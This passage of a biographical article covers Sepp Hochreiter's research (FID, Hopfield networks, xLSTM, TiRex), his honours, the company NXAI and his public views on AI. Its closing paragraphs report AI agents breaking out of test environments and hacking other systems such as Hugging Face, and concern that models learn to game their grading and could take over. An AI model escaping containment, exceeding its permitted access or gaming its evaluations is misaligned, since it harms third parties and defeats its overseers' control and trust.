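That profile does list him as head of the ELLIS Unit Linz. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network that aims to keep top AI research in Europe. Its units are groups of researchers at existing institutions, so the Linz unit overlaps with Hochreiter's institute and the LIT AI Lab. In the acknowledgements of their 2020 paper on Hopfield networks, Hochreiter and his colleagues thank the province of Upper Austria for supporting all three.

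Since October 2024 he has also helped lead Bilateral AI, a research cluster that combines learning from data with logical reasoning. The Austrian Science Fund is financing it until September 2029. The Wilhelm Exner Medal Foundation credits Hochreiter with founding the cluster, but his entry in Johannes Kepler University Linz's research database lists him as one of nine project leaders.

### Training image generators and measuring their results

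Apart from the LSTM, the Linz work that other researchers meet most often is probably a quality measure for generated images. It comes from a 2017 paper by Heusel, Hubert Ramsauer, Unterthiner, Bernhard Nessler and Hochreiter on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network produces images, and a competing discriminator network is trained to tell them from real ones. Each learns from the other's current behaviour, so training can cycle or collapse.

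The paper's first contribution is the two time-scale update rule, which gives the generator and discriminator separate learning rates. In the theory, the generator changes slowly enough for the discriminator to adapt to each version of it. Heusel and his colleagues proved that training then converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by a small change to its own weights. The proof assumes that the learning rates shrink over time and that the discriminator would converge if the generator were held fixed. Real training may not meet the second condition, and a generator at a local equilibrium can still produce poor images, so the experiments are a better guide to the rule's practical value.

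To compare the results, the researchers needed a score. The usual one, the Inception score, looks only at the generated images and never compares them with real ones. Their alternative, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), passes both sets of images through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. For each set, one computes the average m of these numbers and a table C of how they vary together:

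FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With only one number per image, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones 3 and 1, the FID would be 4 + 1 = 5. A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give 0.

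The more the researchers blurred real images or added noise to them, the higher the FID rose, while the Inception score was less consistent. With the new training rule, the FID of an established type of GAN fell from 20.5 to 9.5 on pictures of bedrooms, and from 29.3 to 24.8 on small photographs of objects and animals.

The FID became a standard measure for image generators, including later ones that are not GANs. It depends on which features the Inception network detects and compares only their averages and variation, so it can miss other differences between two sets of images. The score also depends on the number of images. Min Jin Chong and David Forsyth showed in 2020 that the resulting error differs between generators, so a ranking based on too few images can be wrong.

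### Hopfield networks and attention

In 2020 Ramsauer, Hochreiter and 13 co-authors published "Hopfield Networks is All You Need", which connected the Transformer, by then ahead of the LSTM in language processing, to the much older Hopfield network. This type of network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, stores patterns and recovers a complete one from a partial or noisy version. The original from 1982 uses units with only two states and can reliably store only about 14 random patterns per 100 units. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield raised this limit in 2016 with a different formula, and other researchers soon raised it much further. The 2020 paper extends these newer networks from two-state units to continuous values, so they can be used as layers in a network trained by backpropagation.

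Retrieval follows one equation, in which X holds the stored patterns as columns and ξ is the clue:

new ξ = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The network first measures how well the clue matches each stored pattern. The softmax function turns these matches into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network returns the weighted average of the patterns. A larger β gives the best match more weight. For example, if the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the clue is (0.8, 0.2), the result with β = 1 is about (0.65, 0.35), a blend of the two. With β = 10 it is about (0.998, 0.002), almost exactly the first pattern.

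Transformer attention performs the same calculation. The network computes a query for each item in a text, compares it with every item's key, and uses softmax to turn the matches into weights for an average. One retrieval step gives exactly these weights if the queries are the clues, the keys are the stored patterns, and β is 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The Transformer then uses the weights to average the values, which are a further transformation of the patterns.

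Ramsauer and his colleagues proved that the number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with the length of the patterns. If the patterns are far enough apart, the network can retrieve one almost perfectly in a single step. The theory also distinguishes retrieving one pattern from averaging over a few similar patterns or over all of them. They found that the early layers of BERT, a Transformer language model from Google, mostly averaged over many patterns, while later layers tended to average over smaller groups.

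The equation matches a single step exactly, but that does not explain why Transformers work so well. The Transformer was already three years old, and its designers had not derived it from Hopfield networks. A Transformer layer also takes only one step, whereas a Hopfield network can repeat the step until the result stops changing. The more practical outcome was a new type of layer for searching large collections. The Linz group used it to improve on earlier methods for classifying a person's immune status from hundreds of thousands of receptor sequences, only a few of which may be relevant.

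### Honours

Most of Hochreiter's major honours came after 2020, more than two decades after the LSTM paper.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Neural Networks Pioneer Award | IEEE Computational Intelligence Society | The development of LSTM |
| 2023 | German AI Award, innovation category (€35,000) | *WELT*, a German newspaper | LSTM and current work on a language model |
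| 2024 | Hermann von Helmholtz Award | International Neural Network Society | The society's prize for research on perception |
| 2024 | Corresponding member | Austrian Academy of Sciences | Election for scientific achievement |
| 2025 | Member, informatics section | Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences | Election for scientific achievement |
| 2025 | Wilhelm Exner Medal | Wilhelm Exner Medal Foundation, Vienna | LSTM and its commercial use through NXAI |
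| 2026 | Full member | Austrian Academy of Sciences | Election for scientific achievement |

The academy elected Hochreiter a full member in March 2026, the latest of these honours. According to Pressefeuer's *Ferlaino und Hochreiter unter den Neugewählten*, he and the physicist Francesca Ferlaino were the only new full members in mathematics and the natural sciences. The Leopoldina elected him in 2025 (Leopoldina, 2026), but the election is sometimes listed under 2026 because he received the certificate that February.

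Other dates vary too. An older version of the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Sepp Hochreiter*, from 2024, lists the IEEE prize under 2020, but the society announced it in July of that year as the award for 2021. The same version dates the Digitalos, a prize for digital pioneers, to 2022, while the newer one gives 2012. It also lists an Austrian Innovation Award from 2022 and the title of Upper Austrian of the year in business and science from 2019.

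Johannes Kepler University Linz has promoted these prizes with some exaggeration. In its *AI-Pioneer Prof. Hochreiter Presented with the "Neural Networks Pioneer Award"*, the interviewer suggested that almost every Turing Award winner had first received the IEEE prize. But the Turing Award covers all of computer science, and most of its winners never worked on neural networks. Hochreiter said that awards were not particularly important to him. The university's *JKU Researcher Sepp Hochreiter receives German AI Innovation Award*, on the *WELT* prize, said that his unfinished language model was more advanced than GPT-4 in preliminary tests, but gave no results to support this.

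*Wilhelm Exner Medal 2025* (Wilhelm Exner Medal Foundation, 2025) mistakenly places Hochreiter's thesis at the University of Salzburg instead of the Technical University of Munich. The foundation counts nearly 180,000 citations of his papers, more than 100,000 of them for LSTM. Over 130,000 of the total date from 2020 or later.

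## NXAI, xLSTM and his public positions on AI

In the summer of 2023 Hochreiter presented xLSTM, his planned successor to the LSTM, to 25 industry representatives at a hotel on the Arlberg and asked for more than €100 million. According to Hannover Messe's *Millions for XLSTM* (2024), the idea impressed them, but nobody wanted to provide unrestricted funding. One of the guests represented the Austrian industrialist Stefan Pierer, who agreed to invest "many millions". The company, NXAI, was founded in Linz shortly before Christmas.

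### The company and its money

JKU's *AI Made in Europe* dates NXAI's founding to December 2023. Klein's *Sepp Hochreiter on building Europe’s AI future* gives 2024, the company's first full year. Hochreiter had two partners, Pierer Digital Holding and Netural X, a Linz firm that builds start-ups. CEE Legal Matters' *BPV Huegel Advises Josef Hochreiter on Establishing NXAI* puts their shares at 37% each and Hochreiter's at 26%. His share is the smallest, but changes to the articles of an Austrian limited company normally need three quarters of the votes, so he could block them.

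Hochreiter has led research at NXAI, while Albert Ortig has run the business. Netural's *Top research for AI technologies with NXAI* introduced Hochreiter as director of research and development and Ortig as chief executive. Netural later described Hochreiter as chief scientist and co-founder, with Ortig still in charge.

Pierer's money was meant as initial funding, mainly for computing capacity. In 2024 NXAI aimed to raise another $100 million within the year, according to brutkasten's *Hochreiter-Startup NXAI*. By November it aimed to raise €100 million by early 2025, according to Invest in Austria's *NXAI* (2024). It probably did not raise that much. VCBacked's *NXAI* (2023), a database entry online in July 2026, gives total funding as $22.9 million, names Pierer as the investor and lists no round after December 2023. Such databases are often incomplete, and NXAI has not confirmed the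 figure.

Pierer's industrial group has since been through restructuring proceedings. On 3 August 2026 Pierer Industrie announced that it had provided the money to repay one of the affected bonds early. It is unclear whether the crisis affected NXAI, how its shares are divided, or how many people it employed in late 2026.

### How xLSTM works

*xLSTM* (2024), by Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, with Hochreiter as senior author, starts from three weaknesses of the LSTM. The LSTM has trouble replacing a stored value when it encounters a better one, each of its cells holds only a single number, and it must process a text one step at a time.

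Exponential gating deals with the first weakness. An ordinary gate cannot exceed 1, but the new input gate is an exponential function, which has no upper limit. The cell also divides by a running total of the gate values, so its output is a weighted average of what it has received. Suppose a cell holds the value 1 with a weight of 1, and the value 5 arrives with the input gate at e³, or about 20. If the forget gate is at 1, the result is (1 × 1 + 20 × 5) / (1 + 20), or about 4.8. The new value nearly replaces the old one, although the cell erased nothing. Pöppel and colleagues tested this on a search task, in which the network scans a sequence for the item most similar to a given one and reports the number attached to it. The LSTM performed poorly when it had to change its answer after a closer match turned up, and xLSTM did much better.

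The second change replaces the single stored number with a matrix C, a square table of numbers:

C(t) = f · C(t − 1) + i · v · kᵀ

Here f and i are the forget and input gates, v is the value to store, and k is the key to store it under. Both v and k are lists of d numbers, and v · kᵀ is the d × d table of all their products. To retrieve a value, the network multiplies C by a query q that resembles the key. For example, with both gates at 1, storing (3, 5) under the key (1, 0) and (2, 7) under the key (0, 1) gives a matrix with the rows (3, 2) and (5, 7). The query (1, 0) then returns (3, 5). Retrieval is exact only while the keys are at right angles to each other, and a d × d matrix has room for at most d such keys. With more keys, the retrieved values start to mix with one another.

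The cell with the matrix is called the mLSTM. Its gates depend only on the current input, not on the network's previous output, so the mLSTM can train in parallel, like a Transformer. A second type of cell, the sLSTM, keeps the single number and still feeds each step's output into the next step's gates, so it has to run step by step. An xLSTM network can use either type or both.

The main selling point of xLSTM is that its computation grows more slowly with the length of a text than a Transformer's. When a Transformer reads a text, attention compares each token (a word or part of a word) with itself and all the tokens before it. For n tokens that makes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, or about 500,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 50 million for one of 10,000. An xLSTM updates a matrix of fixed size once per token, so a text ten times as long takes ten times the work, rather than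 about a hundred times.

The advantage appears only in longer texts. An update changes all d² entries of the matrix, while a comparison involves only d numbers, so attention requires more computation than the updates once the text is longer than roughly d tokens. A Transformer also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. An xLSTM's memory stays the same size, which reduces the hardware it needs but means it has to compress the earlier text.

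### The 2024 comparison

Before the paper appeared, JKU had announced that xLSTM was faster and "more accurate than all of the previous LLMs", meaning large language models. The published experiments were much more modest. Pöppel and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 300 billion tokens of text. They compared them with Llama, a Transformer design from Meta, and with Mamba and RWKV-4, two designs that also carry a running state. These are the results for the largest size:

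| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Average score on six language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, mLSTM cells only | 1.42 billion | 8.89 | 58.5% |
| xLSTM, one block in eight with sLSTM | 1.42 billion | 9.00 | 58.1% |
| Mamba | 1.48 billion | 9.14 | 58.4% |
| Llama | 1.42 billion | 9.44 | 57.0% |
| RWKV-4 | 1.52 billion | 9.83 | 54.8% |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. A value of 9 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. xLSTM had the lowest perplexity at all four sizes. On the language tests, however, it led Mamba by less than a tenth of a percentage point at the largest size, and the version with some sLSTM cells scored slightly lower than Mamba. The comparison also used RWKV-4, although newer versions existed by then. Pöppel and colleagues explain that they found suitable training settings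 for those versions only after the long runs had begun.

A smaller experiment, with 15 billion tokens, measured the effect of each change. A plain stack of LSTM layers hardly learned and ended with a perplexity of 2,418. Residual connections reduced this to 35.5, and a wider block design reduced it to 26.0. Exponential gating then lowered it to 17.7, and the matrix memory to 13.5. The two new ideas thus nearly halved the perplexity of an LSTM that already used the framework of modern deep networks.

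sLSTM and mLSTM cells have different strengths. In one test, small networks had to track parity, or whether a count is odd or even, which requires updating a single fact at every step. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect, sLSTM and the old LSTM scored 1.0, while mLSTM scored 0.04 and Llama 0.03. sLSTM and the old LSTM can do this because they have step-by-step connections, which mLSTM gives up to train in parallel. For recalling many stored pairs, Pöppel and colleagues still regard Transformers as the gold standard.

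### The model with seven billion parameters

According to brutkasten, NXAI promised that its next model would significantly strengthen Europe's competitiveness in AI. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues presented the model in *xLSTM 7B* in March 2025. They trained the seven-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens, using 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and released it for anyone to download.

At this size the earlier design often became unstable early in training, with sudden spikes in the gradient. The researchers kept the gate inputs between −15 and 15 and started the input gates almost closed, after which only two brief disturbances remained. They also used only mLSTM cells, for speed. Judging by the 2024 tests, the model therefore lost the ability to track a changing state, which had set the LSTM family apart from Transformers.

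On a public set of six tests, xLSTM 7B averaged 0.260. Nine of the 17 other models scored higher, led by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with 0.379. Beck and colleagues call the result "mid-range" and attribute it to the training data, which contained too little mathematics and code early on. That may explain part of the gap, but DCLM-7B, a Transformer from the group that compiled the same dataset, reached 0.282.

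The model did better on speed, generating text about 50% faster than Mamba models of similar size on a single chip serving one user. It was also faster than Llama models, which slowed down as the text grew longer. Its entire memory takes up 134 megabytes, as much as a comparable Transformer needs for 128 tokens. In exchange, it handles long documents less well. In a test with 131,000 tokens, a version with extra training on long texts got only 20% of the answers right, and Llama 3.1 remained the strongest model. Most of the researchers, including Hochreiter, worked for NXAI and so had a commercial interest in the speed figures.

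### TiRex and the move into industry

NXAI now presents a forecasting model, TiRex, as its flagship. TiRex predicts time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as electricity use or machine temperature. It is a foundation model, so users can apply it to a new series without retraining it. The change of direction suits xLSTM because sensors produce data continuously and factories often have only small computers on site.

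Hochreiter and colleagues published the forecasting model TiRex in 2025. According to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), TiRex consists of sLSTM cells and has 35 million parameters, a two-hundredth as many as the language model. It divides a series into short segments, treats the whole future as missing data and fills it in. Many other forecasting models predict one segment, feed it back in as if it were real data and then predict the next, so their errors build up.

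GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, measures a forecast's error relative to that of a simple rule, so lower scores are better. *Reverso* (February 2026) reports a score of 0.716 for TiRex. This was slightly better than the 0.720 of Amazon's Chronos-2, a model four times its size, when Chronos-2 was not trained on any of the benchmark's data. But Google's TimesFM-2.5 had reached 0.705 and the small FlowState 0.701. The paper's own model, also called Reverso, scored 0.706 with only 2.6 million parameters. TiRex was still good for its size, but it was no longer the most accurate model or the most compact.

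*TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor in July 2026, with Hochreiter again as senior author. The new model can forecast several related series together and use facts known in advance, such as public holidays. It scored 0.697 on GIFT-Eval. On a second benchmark, which tests the use of such additional information, it beat each rival except Chronos-2 on at least 65% of the tasks. TiRex-2 and Chronos-2 each won about half the tasks against the other, but Chronos-2, which has more than twice as many parameters, had the better overall score.

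TiRex-2 can also take in new data indefinitely, using the same amount of computation for each segment. In a test on artificial data, its accuracy held up over 32 million time steps, about 4,000 times the longest stretch it had seen in training. An attention layer combines the different series at each time step, so the model is not purely recurrent. Without this layer, its score on the second benchmark fell from 45.5 to about 36. Because the attention runs across series and not along time, the computation it needs per time step does not grow with the length of the data.

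Hochreiter's next target is robots. *KI-Forscher Hochreiter* (Judex, 2026), an interview in the Austrian business magazine *trend*, quotes him in its headline: "We are building the brain for robots." In a talk on 17 August 2026, which Maier's laboratory recorded, he divided the history of AI into basic research, the scaling of ever larger models, and a third phase, now beginning, in which AI moves into machines. He argued that a robot needs a working memory for the present situation and an episodic memory of past ones, so that it can recognise a familiar situation and adapt its behaviour. A network that uses a fixed amount of computation per step is a sensible choice for a machine that must react in time on its own hardware. But the robot brain is still a plan, and NXAI's published benchmark results are for text and time series.

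The NXAI team won an innovation prize in 2025 that is sometimes called a "State Award" in English, which could mean either Austria's national *Staatspreis* or a provincial award. Judging by the name and NXAI's location, it was probably Upper Austria's *Landespreis für Innovation*, whose 2026 winners include a metals laboratory (APA-OTS, *Innovative Titanumformung*, 2026).

### Public positions on AI

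Most of the *trend* interview concerned AI and society. Asked for a single recommendation to politicians, Hochreiter said they should reduce people's fear of the technology. He accepts that AI needs laws and standards, just as cars need traffic rules, but wants them introduced once people have used AI and are familiar with it. He argued that people who are afraid of AI never learn to handle it. NXAI sells AI to industrial companies, so he also stands to gain if they become less reluctant to use it.

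He has followed the EU's AI Act since its early drafts and recalls exchanging many emails with members of the European Parliament who, he said, had no idea what AI was. His main complaint is about how the Act defines AI. As he paraphrases it, the definition covers anything that turns an input into an output through complex calculations, which would include the sine function. The actual wording is narrower, requiring a system to operate with some autonomy and infer from its input how to produce an output. But he is right that the boundary is hard to draw, and he admits he has no easy definition either.

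He also objects to identifying general-purpose AI by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²³ operations, as the European Commission's guidelines on the Act do. The threshold matters to his own company because training xLSTM 7B took just under that amount, about 9.7 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb of six per parameter and token.

Hochreiter considers a few fears justified. He thinks AI can surround people with information that confirms their prejudices and can manipulate them, even in elections. He also worries that American and Chinese companies control all the large language models. He said that chatbots trained on American texts pass on American moral ideas, and that Europe could lose cultural knowledge that nobody feeds into them. He thinks it is too late for politicians to change this, since they cannot dictate the training data of US companies,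 but that Europe should at least preserve its books so that people can later check what was in them. His concern about American and Chinese control matches NXAI's early promise of a European language model, though the company has since put forecasting first. In the introduction, Judex also mentions the dilemma Hochreiter would face if US investors offered a lot of money for his inventions.

He is optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. He expects it to change most of them, abolish a few, and create more new ones than it abolishes, for instance in checking AI's results. He offered no figures for this.

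Hochreiter rejects the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. "People kill people," he said. He argued that AI might make them more efficient at it, but that it has no will of its own and does only what people have taught it. He compared it to a child raised by adults to be a criminal. He added that the same technology that steers drones in Ukraine can help farmers water and fertilise their wheat more precisely.

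Judex then raised an incident from a few weeks earlier, in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of a secure environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hochreiter called it a pure "PR-Gag", a publicity stunt. He argued that an AI system does not start working by itself, so someone must have given it an instruction, and someone must have left a way to the internet open. If it was told to look for every possible route to a result, he said, it would include routes its operators had not wanted.

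That plausibly explains how such an escape happens, but it does not make the escape a stunt. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg. According to the same report, the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies, an outcome that companies seeking publicity would be unlikely to want.

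Other prominent researchers take the larger danger far more seriously. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to found modern neural network research, said that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Hochreiter's point about free will does not address this concern, because a model can learn such behaviour in training without a will of its own.
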